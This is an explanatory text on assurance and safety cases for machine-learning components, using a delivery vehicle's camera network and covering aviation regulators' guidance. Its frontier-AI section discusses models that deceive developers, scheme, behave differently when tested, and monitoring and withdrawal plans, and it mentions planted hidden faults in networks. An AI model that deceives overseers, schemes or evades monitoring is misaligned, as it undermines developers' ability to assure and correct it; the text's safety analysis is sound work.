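The delivery vehicle's assessor now has a braking proof, a test record, a monitor and some partial explanations of the camera network. None of them alone shows that the vehicle stops for people, and there may be gaps between them. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is that the system is safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases formally began in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

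### How an assurance case works

The top claim is what the developer wants the assessor to accept. The developer divides it into subclaims, and divides those again, until evidence such as a proof or a test result can support each one directly. The case also lists its assumptions, which are claims it uses without supporting them. It records doubts, known as defeaters, next to the claims they challenge, along with the developer's answers. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the lowest-level claims as leaves.

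A case can fail even if all its evidence is good, because a claim may not follow from its subclaims. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask developers to make each step deductive, so that the claim must be true if its subclaims are. This often requires an extra claim, called a side-claim. Suppose the developer argues that the vehicle is safe because it handles each of 12 listed hazards. The step is deductive only with the side-claim that the list is complete and that the vehicle also handles hazards that occur together.

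The step from evidence to a useful claim needs the same care. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) illustrate this with planes that returned damaged from combat in the Second World War. They had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But planes with heavy engine damage had not come back to be counted, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes.

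For the delivery vehicle, the measured claim is that the camera network missed nobody in 30,000 test encounters, and the useful claim is that it misses at most 1 in 10,000 people on the declared streets. The side-claim linking them is that the test encounters represent those streets and that the labels are right.

### Three methods for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process for building a safety case while developing a learned component. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the component, preparing data, training, verifying and deploying. Each stage after scoping ends with its own argument, and the whole process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

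The closest published case to the delivery vehicle uses this process. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a simulator, and released both the software and the complete safety case for its learned component. The case was large even though they deliberately kept the operational domain minimal. They conclude that the evidence for the component is sufficient, but they also report a problem that limits how far this conclusion applies to a real street. Their synthetic images gave them poor examples of scenes without a pedestrian, because a simulator contains far fewer bins, posters and statues than a city. They also found that the formula for choosing between trained models contains essential safety trade-offs, such as how many false alarms to accept for one fewer missed pedestrian. An assessor should therefore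 ask who chose that formula and why.

Assurance 2.0 is a general set of demands on the reasoning in an assurance case. Among other things, it requires deductive steps and a thorough search for doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby write that justified confidence requires near-complete understanding of how a system works, and they leave the new problems of machine learning to other papers. Taken literally, their standard rules out the camera network. The vehicle's case can still use their rules of argument if it relies as little as possible on how the network works and records as a doubt anything about it that nobody understands.

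The Overarching Properties came out of an initiative that the US aviation regulator launched in 2016. They are three claims that a developer must establish for any product:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want.
- Correctness: the implementation does what the definition requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

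Innocuity is the hardest of the three properties for a neural network, because nobody can separate the weights that detect people from the rest. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the three properties are too abstract to be a complete route to certification without further detail.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, tried the properties on a small learned system that uses current and voltage to identify which light is plugged into an aircraft's electronics. One network rejects unfamiliar devices and another classifies the rest. Mistaking another device for a light could start a fire. Luettig and colleagues report that the properties helped them find several defeaters in the machine learning they had used.

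The three methods are compatible. AMLAS sets out the work for a developer to do, Assurance 2.0 helps an assessor judge whether the results support the claims, and the Overarching Properties supply those claims. For the delivery vehicle, AMLAS would organise the work on the camera network, but the argument also has to cover the braking rule and the street.

### The argument for the delivery vehicle

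The top claim must state a maximum failure rate and the conditions under which it holds. Suppose the developer claims that on the declared streets, at up to 10 m/s and in the declared weather, the vehicle fails to stop for at most 2 in 10,000 of the people who are ahead of it while it still has room to stop. The claim is limited to people the vehicle has room to stop for because no braking layer can stop from 10 m/s for someone who steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead. The case therefore needs a separate claim about how that person is protected. For example, a limit of 7 m/s beside parked vans would reduce the stopping distance to 6.3 m.

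The main argument has five leaves.

| Leaf | What it must establish | Support | Where it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking proof | If the signal is on and the distance is right, the vehicle stops in time | Proved | Weak brakes, late decisions or wrong distances |
| Rule against requirement | Braking for a "person ahead" is what people near the vehicle need | Judged | A missing case, such as reversing |
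| Miss rate | The camera network misses at most 1 in 10,000 people in the tested conditions | Measured | An unrepresentative sample or wrong labels |
| Monitor | At most 1 in 10,000 encounters happen in unfamiliar conditions that the monitor fails to detect | Measured | Unfamiliar scenes that nobody thought to test |
| Limits of the operational domain | The declared conditions match the ones tested, and the operator keeps to them | Judged | Changes in the streets or careless operation |

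The monitor's figure comes from the earlier example, in which it misses five unfamiliar scenes in 50,000 encounters a day. A cautious developer assumes that the camera network fails in all five, and that the vehicle stops safely whenever the monitor does trigger. The total failure rate is then at most

1/10,000 + 1/10,000 = 2 in 10,000

The braking proof adds nothing to this total if its assumptions are true. Those assumptions need their own evidence, so even the leaf marked "proved" depends on measurements of braking force, delay and distance. If the distance sensor caused a failure in another 1 in 10,000 encounters, the total would be 3 in 10,000.

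The two judged leaves have no rate. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) calls it essential to argue that the safety requirements have no significant gaps, but does not develop that argument. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) proposes a chain of argument from a numerical safety target for the whole system down to tests of the learned component. Such a chain helps set the target for the miss rate, but somebody still has to judge whether the rule covers reversing.

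An assessor could accept every leaf of the argument and still refuse a certificate, because this top claim may allow too much risk. With 50,000 encounters a day, it allows ten failures to stop each day. If one in 100 of those failures led to a collision, the fleet would hit someone about every ten days.

The argument also depends on having a separate "person ahead" signal. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable arguments for driving systems in which one model turns images and language into driving actions. Such a model may have no signal that a braking rule can use, so the developer would have to add a separate detector or rely on tests of the whole vehicle.

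### How much confidence the top claim deserves

All five leaves are necessary, so the top claim cannot be more probable than the weakest of them. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident in the braking proof and its assumptions, 80% in the rule, 95% in the miss rate, 90% in the monitor and 90% in the limits of the domain. Confidence in the top claim is then at most 80%. If the leaves are independent, it is the product of the five figures, or 61%. In the worst case the doubts never overlap, and the assessor has to add them:

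1% + 20% + 5% + 10% + 10% = 46%

This leaves 54%. A perfect braking proof would raise that figure by only one percentage point, while halving the doubt about the rule would raise it by ten. The developer should look for missing cases before improving the proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that deleting part of an argument raises the calculated confidence, so a careless or dishonest developer could inflate it. If the developer left out the leaf about the rule, the product would rise from 61% to 76%, although the case would be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check that the argument is logically sound before calculating anything. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 other methods for calculating confidence. They varied the inventors' own examples and showed that all 12 methods can give implausible results.

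Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, now recommend different formulas for different kinds of argument step. For a claim divided by hazard, they use a weighted average. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from other cases. If confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted average is 90.5%, which is higher than the confidence in the weakest part.

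That makes sense if exactly one of the three situations will occur. But a delivery fleet will eventually meet all three, so a claim that it handles every hazard cannot be more than 80% probable. The average is better for tracking how much of the risk the developer has dealt with. Either way, the inputs are personal judgements, and the results are more useful for finding weak leaves than for deciding whether to certify.

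### The unexplained part of the network as a recorded doubt

Engineers can explain only part of what the camera network computes. The unexplained part may make the network miss people in ways the test did not reveal, and the assurance case records this as a doubt about the leaf claim about the miss rate. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, a claim with an unanswered doubt counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top claim.

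The doubt is too vague to answer, so the developer should split it by cause. One possible cause is an accidental fault that shows up in ordinary conditions. The test already covers this, because it includes misses that nobody can explain. If the sample is random and large enough, the unexplained part is unlikely to cause more than 1 miss in 10,000 under those conditions.

The test gives weaker evidence about a fault that affects a small group of people. For wheelchair users, it supports only a miss rate of 1 in 100, so resolving this doubt requires a separate test with them.

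The network may also fail when conditions change. The monitor and the domain limits only partly address this risk. A separate sensor that rarely fails at the same time as the camera would address it better.

Finally, someone may have planted a hidden fault. Testing and inspection can both miss it, so the argument has to rely on the training records, perhaps with a second detector from an unrelated supplier. A complete and verified explanation of the network would resolve all four doubts, but nobody can produce one for a camera network.

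The developer may accept some unresolved doubts as residual risks. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the chance of being wrong, combined with the worst consequences, is below a stated threshold. Small doubts can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from an automatic code check might be acceptable when 100 would not be. The doubt about wheelchair users is too large to accept, since it could mean missing five people a day.

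### Errors an assessor should look for

The most tempting error is to conclude that the system is compliant because the rule is enforced. The assessor can catch this by checking, at each step, whether the claim could be false even if all its subclaims were true. Here it could, because the braking layer can obey its rule perfectly while the camera network misses five people a day. The step also needs subclaims that the rule expresses the requirement and that the signal is on when a person is there.

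Counting one test set twice is harder to notice, because the results may appear in separate reports. Suppose one report concludes from the 30,000 encounters that the camera network missed nobody, and another concludes from the same encounters that the vehicle always stopped. If each justified 95% confidence and they were independent, the doubts would multiply:

5% × 5% = 0.25%

This would give 99.75% confidence. But if the sample contained no wet evenings, both reports have the same gap, and confidence should stay at about 95%.

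An example from Bloomfield and Rushby shows how sensitive such calculations are to doubt about independence. They combine 95% confidence from testing with 90% from an automatic analysis of the code, which gives 99.5%. They then multiply by their 90% confidence that the two are suitably independent and get 89.5%, less than from testing alone. Extra evidence that agrees with the test should not reduce confidence. When independence is doubtful, an assessor can use Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious formula for overlapping evidence, which takes the stronger result and ignores the other.

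Developers may also present an explanation as if it were a proof. One way to expose this is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. A measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend is

(*P*(evidence if true) − *P*(evidence if false)) ÷ (*P*(evidence if true) + *P*(evidence if false))

Suppose engineers find that the network uses the outline of walking legs to detect people. They might expect this finding with 90% probability if the network had no hidden fault and 85% if it had one. The measure is then only about 0.03, so the finding is almost no evidence about whether the network has a hidden fault. By contrast, a test of 30,000 encounters with no misses has a 74% chance of occurring if the network misses 1 in 100,000 people and a 5% chance if it misses 1 in 10,000, so the measure is 0.87.

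An unexamined environment model can pass several reviews, because a program that checks a proof does not check whether its premises are true. The braking proof passes even if a wet road makes the brakes weaker than assumed, or if the assumed delay or walking speed is wrong. Each of these assumptions should be a separate claim in the case, with a measurement, a date and the name of someone responsible for repeating the measurement. If the case lists one only as an assumption, the assessor should treat it as an open question.

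### Safety cases for frontier models

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. Many of the published safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are sketches or templates that show what a full case might contain.

*Safety Cases* (2024) lists 16 arguments a developer could use and rates each on how soon a developer could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. One of the highest-ranked arguments depends on a model's written reasoning, which training can make less reliable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) instead builds on a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

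Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute published a template for arguing that a model cannot give much help with cyberattacks. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) reviews a part of the template about withdrawing a dangerous system within a week. That part has three subclaims: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within one more day.

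The reviewers put their confidence in these at 48%, 81% and 56%. Each step depends on the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the three and get about 22%. The detection claim also had a recorded doubt against its evidence, and the template left open whether the developer would resolve or accept it. Barrett and colleagues state that if such a doubt is significant and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case fails. An open doubt is less surprising in a template than in a finished case. Still, the low figure shows that a plan with three uncertain steps can be unlikely to work even if each step sounds plausible.

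Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, criticise the wider literature. In the cyberattack template, the claim that the system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. They also object that most frontier safety cases cover only the decision to deploy. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A safety case should likewise cover the choice of training data, the training methods and what happens after release.

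This criticism is fair, and it applies to planted faults, where the training records may be the best evidence available. But records of careful decisions are weaker evidence for a frontier model than for an aircraft. Engineers can usually calculate how a thicker part changes the strength of a wing, while AI developers often cannot predict how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour.

Their own example has gaps too. Its top claim is that a frontier system does not lead to a catastrophe, but the example covers only two dangers: a model that deceives its developers, and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They chose these as illustrations, but a real case would need the side-claim that no other danger could cause a catastrophe.

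They also cite a training method that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk, which seems too generous without further argument. A rate of 1% could be far too high for a model that takes millions of actions, and the rate could be higher in ordinary use if the model recognises when it is being tested.

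### Confirmation bias and the replies

People who build a case for a system tend to look for evidence in its favour. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made. They report that Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. They also report that Bowen and colleagues worry developers could stop testing once they have one compelling case.

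Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections apply to badly made cases. In established practice, developers collect evidence about risks from the start of a project and keep revising the case until they retire the system. This answers the worry that testing will stop, but it doesn't prevent bias, because a team can maintain a biased case for years.

Bloomfield and Rushby take the problem more seriously. They value outside reviewers but note that reviewers usually come in late and only occasionally. They therefore want developers to look for doubts at every step and to consider writing a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* makes bias one of the standard doubts a developer has to answer.

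These measures probably help, though Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that how to handle defeaters in practice needs more evaluation. However, developers can choose which doubts to record. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that counts how many recorded doubts the developer has resolved. A developer could resolve 19 trivial doubts, leave open the one about the unexplained part of the camera network, and report 19 out of 20.

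Having someone outside the company write the countercase would be safer. They would try to show that the delivery vehicle fails to stop for more than 2 in 10,000 people, starting with wet evenings, wheelchair users and reversing out of driveways. They would need access to the vehicle and a budget for their own tests, since otherwise they could only list doubts for the developer to dismiss.

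## What aviation regulators accept

The assurance case for the delivery vehicle records the unexplained part of the camera network as a doubt, and an authority must decide whether the developer has answered it well enough. Aviation authorities have been unusually explicit about what they would accept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote general objectives for learned components before approving any. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to work out what evidence it needs one real product at a time. Neither agency demands a complete explanation of a network. Neither regulates street vehicles, but the delivery vehicle is still a useful test of their ideas.

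### Learning assurance

The main guidance from EASA is Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. It isn't binding, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular product until formal rules exist. The paper sorts systems by how much authority they have. A Level 1 system informs or advises a person, who makes every decision. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. A Level 3 system has full authority, with or without a remote supervisor. The delivery vehicle would be Level 3, which Issue 02 does not yet cover.

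EASA uses learning assurance in place of tracing requirements to lines of code. The developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The component must also work on new inputs and tolerate small disturbances.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, refining requirements down one side and verifying the result up the other. In a joint project in 2019 and 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight software, added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. The developer builds datasets from the requirements, trains a model and evaluates it on held-back test data. It then converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again there. A separate check confirms that the data met the requirements and that the developer used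 the data correctly.

A second project tried these ideas on a camera system that detects other aircraft. In the project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) consider it fundamental that a model keeps its performance guarantees when it moves to the aircraft's computer. They add that no such guarantee holds unless inputs in service resemble those the developer planned for, which a runtime monitor has to check. They also warn that evaluating several models on the same test set can invalidate the result unless the developer controls it carefully, since one of them may pass by luck. The project completed the outline of a process but didn't lead directly to an approval, and the report carries a disclaimer that nobody should expect one because of it.

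The coverage objectives are among the hardest. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the operational domain contains no safety gaps. One method it suggests is to divide the domain into boxes and check the data in each. Suppose the delivery company describes its encounters by four quantities, such as light, rain, distance and walking speed, and splits each into ten ranges. That makes 10,000 boxes, so 30,000 test encounters put an average of three in each. By the formula behind the Rule of Three, three encounters without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate in that box is below 63%. With ten quantities there would be 10 billion boxes, nearly all of them empty.

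Counting boxes also can't reveal a quantity that nobody listed. If the company never recorded whether people used wheelchairs, every box could be full and the network could still miss wheelchair users. Counting boxes therefore helps to find gaps in the data, but full boxes are only weak evidence that no gaps remain.

Another objective requires limits on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect developers to meet it with both testing and theory. For the camera network, a separate test gives a far tighter limit than the theoretical bounds, so developers would rely mainly on the test. They also list formal analysis of networks among the methods being studied as possible acceptable evidence. For example, proofs of local robustness could help show that a model meets the objectives on small disturbances.

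EASA mostly leaves the choice of method to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting several of these objectives. That leaves room for better methods, but it also means a developer can do years of work before learning whether EASA finds it sufficient.

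### Explanations for developers and for users

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. The suitable level of detail and timing depend on who needs the information.

Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need development explainability, which should help them connect inputs to outputs, find the model's limits and detect bias in the model or its data. They usually have time to study a detailed explanation. Pilots and air traffic controllers need operational explainability, with explanations brief enough to use while they work. For example, a pilot on final approach can use a warning that the system no longer detects the runway, but doesn't have time to study a diagram of a circuit inside the model.

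For the delivery vehicle, development explainability might mean test results for the "person ahead" signal, experiments to find which visual cues the network uses, and recordings that investigators could examine after a collision. No one on board could use an operational explanation because the vehicle carries no people, but a remote supervisor might need to know why it had stopped.

Learning assurance is supposed to open the black box "as much as practicable", but EASA does not say what share of a network the developer must be able to explain. This is much less strict than the pilots' demand, described earlier, to exclude black-box systems from safety roles. What is practicable will also change. If interpretability research improves, a developer in 2030 may have to explain more of a camera network than a developer could explain of a similar one in 2026.

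In EASA's definition, "reliable" matters as much as "understandable". Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps as one technique a developer might use, but some heatmaps are unfaithful. An assessor could therefore reasonably reject a heatmap under that definition, however clear it looks, unless the developer had tested it on the network in question.

### When the black box stays partly closed

EASA provides for partial interpretability through safety risk mitigation, because it expects that the black box "may not always be opened to a sufficient extent". A developer may be unable to fully meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability, and two safety risk mitigation objectives address the unaccounted-for risk that this leaves.

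Under objective SRM-01, the developer decides whether it has met those objectives well enough, or whether the system needs a dedicated extra layer of protection to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The developer should consider how fully it has met the objectives, any experience from service, the system's level of authority and how critical the component is. Extra protection is more likely to be necessary when the system has more authority or a more critical function.

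In Objective SRM-02, EASA asks the developer to provide that protection. It first suggests monitoring the component's output and, when something is wrong, disabling the AI system and switching to a traditional backup. This is essentially the Simplex architecture. The small table of corrections that Christensen and colleagues attach to their collision-avoidance networks serves a similar purpose. Its other suggestion is a switch that lets the user turn the function off, so that wrong outputs don't distract them. A switch is useful when an adviser makes obvious mistakes, but it does little when a detector misses things, because the user may never find out.

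Mitigation may make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments. Having a monitor would not excuse the delivery company from assessing what happens when the vehicle reverses out of a driveway. The safety assessment also has to cover the backup, and may require it to be independent of the learned component.

Under that requirement, the braking layer counts as an independent backup for the driving policy but not for the camera network, because the camera network supplies the braking layer's "person ahead" signal.

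A real backup for the camera might be a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest solid object in the vehicle's path, with ordinary code that brakes when that distance is too short. Although engineers can't define "person" exactly, they can define "something solid within 12 m" well enough to write and test requirements for it. The braking proof would carry over with little change. The vehicle would also stop for cardboard boxes and low branches, and engineers would need separate evidence that the scanner copes with rain, dirt and dark clothing that reflects little light. Still, this is probably the most promising way to apply EASA's idea to the vehicle, because it replaces a rule about people with a cruder one that doesn't depend on a learned concept.

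EASA says the strategy should be proportionate to the "residual risk/unknown", which is hard to apply because nobody can measure how much risk the unexplained part of a network carries. The cautious choice is to assume the network can fail at any moment and to design the backup so that the system is still safe when it does. The evidence about the network then mainly shows how often the backup will have to act. If no backup can do the whole job, as with an aircraft-detection camera that detects things no other sensor does, the developer has to justify the unexplained part in the safety argument.

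### The exclusion of the most critical functions

Even with mitigation, EASA initially accepts learned components only below assurance levels A and B, which cover failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. It cites limited experience from service and says there is no agreed way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it accepts only the lowest level, D. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a network gets no lighter treatment just because it is part of a larger system.

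If the delivery vehicle were an aircraft, its camera network would probably fall at level A or B in the present design, because missing a pedestrian can kill someone. EASA would then reject it however good the test results were. The rule is blunt, but its advantage over judging each case on its merits is that a developer can't get around it with plausible explanations of the network.

### What the 2025 and 2026 proposals change

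EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025, and presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), they cover data-driven systems that assist people or work in a team with them (Levels 1 and 2). Halldale lists safety risk mitigation among the framework's key elements, next to explainability and human oversight, so the proposal keeps that provision at least in name.

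The rules are still some way from taking effect. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas such as aircraft and air traffic control. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* said this second proposal was planned for 2026.

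In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations with no person present. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes their safety risk mitigation as managing the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight.

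If that description is accurate, the provision has moved. In Issue 02, the reason for extra protection was that people could not explain or assure the network well enough, whatever its level. A separate EASA paper (2026), written for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, is consistent with a smaller role for mitigation. It summarises the framework under four themes (AI assurance, transparency, human oversight and ethics), and mitigation is not one of them. A one-line description and a short summary are weak evidence of a policy change, and the proposed rules for Levels 1 and 2 seem to be evidence against one.

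Restricting mitigation to Level 3 would be a mistake. Having a pilot watch a network's output doesn't make the network easier to understand, and a pilot can't correct for an aircraft that neither the pilot nor the system has seen. EASA warns in its conference paper that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

The essay also reports that EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to limit the uncertainty instead. The declared operational domain substitutes for traceability. The developer can't trace an output to a requirement, but can show that the system produced it under conditions it was built to handle. This is much weaker evidence. All five people the camera network misses each day could be on declared streets in declared weather, and being inside the domain shows only that the test results should apply to them.

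For Level 3 systems, EASA proposes that an independent oversight system could replace the human monitor. For the delivery vehicle, this could be the laser scanner or a far more ambitious system. If the oversight system were a neural network, it would need its own evidence, and an assessor would have to check whether it missed the same people as the camera.

As the essay describes it, Issue 03 would also let a system that demonstrably makes operations safer qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures or below a set floor. A board within EASA would decide which systems qualify. The argument for this is sound. A device that warns the pilot of a small plane about nine out of ten nearby aircraft could save lives where pilots had no such device before, and a rule based only on the aircraft it misses might keep it off the market. But the benefit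 has to be measured in use, because pilots who trust the device may look out of the window less.

### Symbolic and hybrid AI

Many formally constrained models combine a network with logic, so EASA's classification of the logic matters. According to Issue 02, strict aviation standards were pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based methods. In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, slides that accompanied the 2025 proposal, Waller defines logic- and knowledge-based AI as solving problems by drawing inferences from a base of logic or knowledge. Hybrid AI combines this approach with machine learning, for example in neuro-symbolic reasoning, the combination of networks and logic discussed earlier.

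According to the essay, Issue 03 distinguishes symbolic AI from a traditional program whose rules a person wrote by hand and can fully trace. On this reading, the vehicle's braking layer isn't AI. Its developer could certify it as ordinary software, under standards like DO-178C, and apply the new objectives only to the two networks. A system like DeepProbLog would be hybrid AI, and its developer would need evidence for both its network and its logic.

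This seems the right boundary, because the braking layer is the part people understand completely. It also gives developers a good reason to keep the formal rule small and separate, since they lose the benefit of the older, better-understood standards if they train the rule and the network together or embed the rule in a large reasoning engine.

The labels can mislead, because EASA also classes large language models as hybrid AI even though a language model by itself does not enforce any formal rule. An assessor who reads "hybrid" in an application should still ask which component enforces which rule.

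EASA's conference paper applies a similar principle to AI tools that engineers use during development. A tool may not need approval if someone fully and independently verifies everything it produces. If people rely on its output without such a check, the tool needs approval, with rigour that matches the risk. An AI system that writes proofs for the braking layer would probably not need approval, since a proof checker such as Lean verifies each one. An AI system that labels the camera network's test images would need it unless people checked the labels.

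### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, developers should use the existing certification process wherever it still works, and the FAA will settle new questions case by case. The FAA wants to begin with low-criticality functions and with models that stop learning before they enter service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because the people who design the system must be responsible for it.

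Its best-documented case is a system from Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft electronics, that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate the recommendation but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at level D, where a failure has at most a minor effect.

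Collins filed a white paper with three kinds of evidence:

- the design of the network, its intended use and the conditions in which it should work
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and how it trained the network
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness rules. The FAA recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document it uses to settle questions that its regulations don't answer. This issue paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standards for equipment. The network was only a software component, but that did not reduce the usual assurance requirements.

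Nothing in this list explains the network's weights, so the case shows that the FAA can accept a network without such an explanation, at least where a mistake has minor effects. It is less clear how far this applies to the camera network. Collins and the FAA chose the function because it was easy. Besides the function's low criticality, engineers had an older algorithm that can, in principle, supply the right answer for as many simulated test flights as they want, which makes it close to a complete specification. No algorithm can supply the right answers for images of people in the same way.

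The account also comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer, one of its three authors, works at Collins. An agreed means of compliance is a plan for showing that a product meets the rules. It settles what evidence will count, which is useful to the next applicant, but it does not certify the finished product.

### The finished network or the process behind it

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard that both regulators could accept, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It describes how to develop a learned component, from requirements and data through training to installation. The FAA has objected that the draft concentrates on this process and does not give enough attention to the finished network. In meetings with industry, the FAA set out six characteristics that a developer should turn into requirements and then demonstrate on the deployed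 system.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Example for the camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the development data | Misses on labelled images |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the operational domain, called intended, and outside it, called unintended | What it reports on declared streets, and in snow if the domain excludes snow |
| Expected error | Statistical error when the model is in use | The miss rate in new encounters |
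| Confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | The 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | Whether faint noise can turn the signal off |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Images for every declared kind of street, light and weather |

An assessor can check nearly all of this from outside the network, and none of it requires interpretability. A good argument for the FAA's emphasis is that a strict process cannot make a faultless camera network likely, the way it can for ordinary software. Two companies could follow the same process and produce camera networks of very different quality, and only tests of the finished networks would reveal the difference.

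But the FAA's six characteristics include no substitute for structural coverage as a way to look for unintended functions, which is where partial interpretability matters. The FAA calls any output inside the operational domain "intended behaviour", so a planted fault or a tendency to ignore wheelchairs would count as intended if it appeared on a declared street. It would show up only as an error, and only if the tests happened to include it.

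Process records can help here because they may show who had access to the training data, how many networks the developer tried before one passed, and whether test images had leaked into training. An assessor of the camera network should ask for both process records and test results, and should not accept a weak test because the process was thorough.

The committee's description suggests the disagreement is partly about emphasis. In slides presented to the FAA in August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE call their approach performance-based and equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. They also state that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For a network that sometimes misses people, "correct" can only mean that it misses no more than its requirement allows, and the assessor still has to judge whether the requirement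 allows too many misses.

The first version of the standard will cover only models trained on labelled examples that no longer learn in service. For aircraft, it will apply only to levels C and D, which matches EASA's limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has no agreement on how to handle levels A and B. Air traffic control software has its own scale of levels. In August 2025 the draft covered that software up to software assurance level 2, which EASA's concept paper initially excludes. A developer working at that level could follow the standard and still have an application EASA would not accept.

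### Progress by late 2026

Bezzecchi and colleagues, writing in about 2025, expected EASA's first approvals by the end of that year and the new standard by the middle of 2026. SAE members sent about 1,800 comments on the draft in their first ballot, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE now aims to publish the standard by 31 December 2026, later than planned, and expects the supporting material, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning by the middle of 2027.

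The delay also affects EASA's rulemaking. EASA had told the committee it was worried the standard might not be ready in time to support its rules. Without the standard, EASA would have objectives in law but no agreed industry method for meeting them.

The first approvals also seem to have taken longer than expected. In the undated report *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected them within 12 months, possibly for systems that warn pilots when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway, and then for systems that detect other aircraft. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists its recent guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product. The list might leave out an approval granted to a single company, so it is only weak evidence that there were none. It does suggest that approving learned components in aircraft was not yet routine.

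The products closest to approval keep a person in charge. Ryan reports that at EASA's conference in Cologne that month, the finalists in a competition for AI systems included one that helps crews compare options during a flight. Its maker stressed that the pilot still makes the decisions. Regulators can gain experience from such products at little risk. But a good record as an adviser is only limited evidence for letting a system act alone, because the pilot's corrections contributed to that record.

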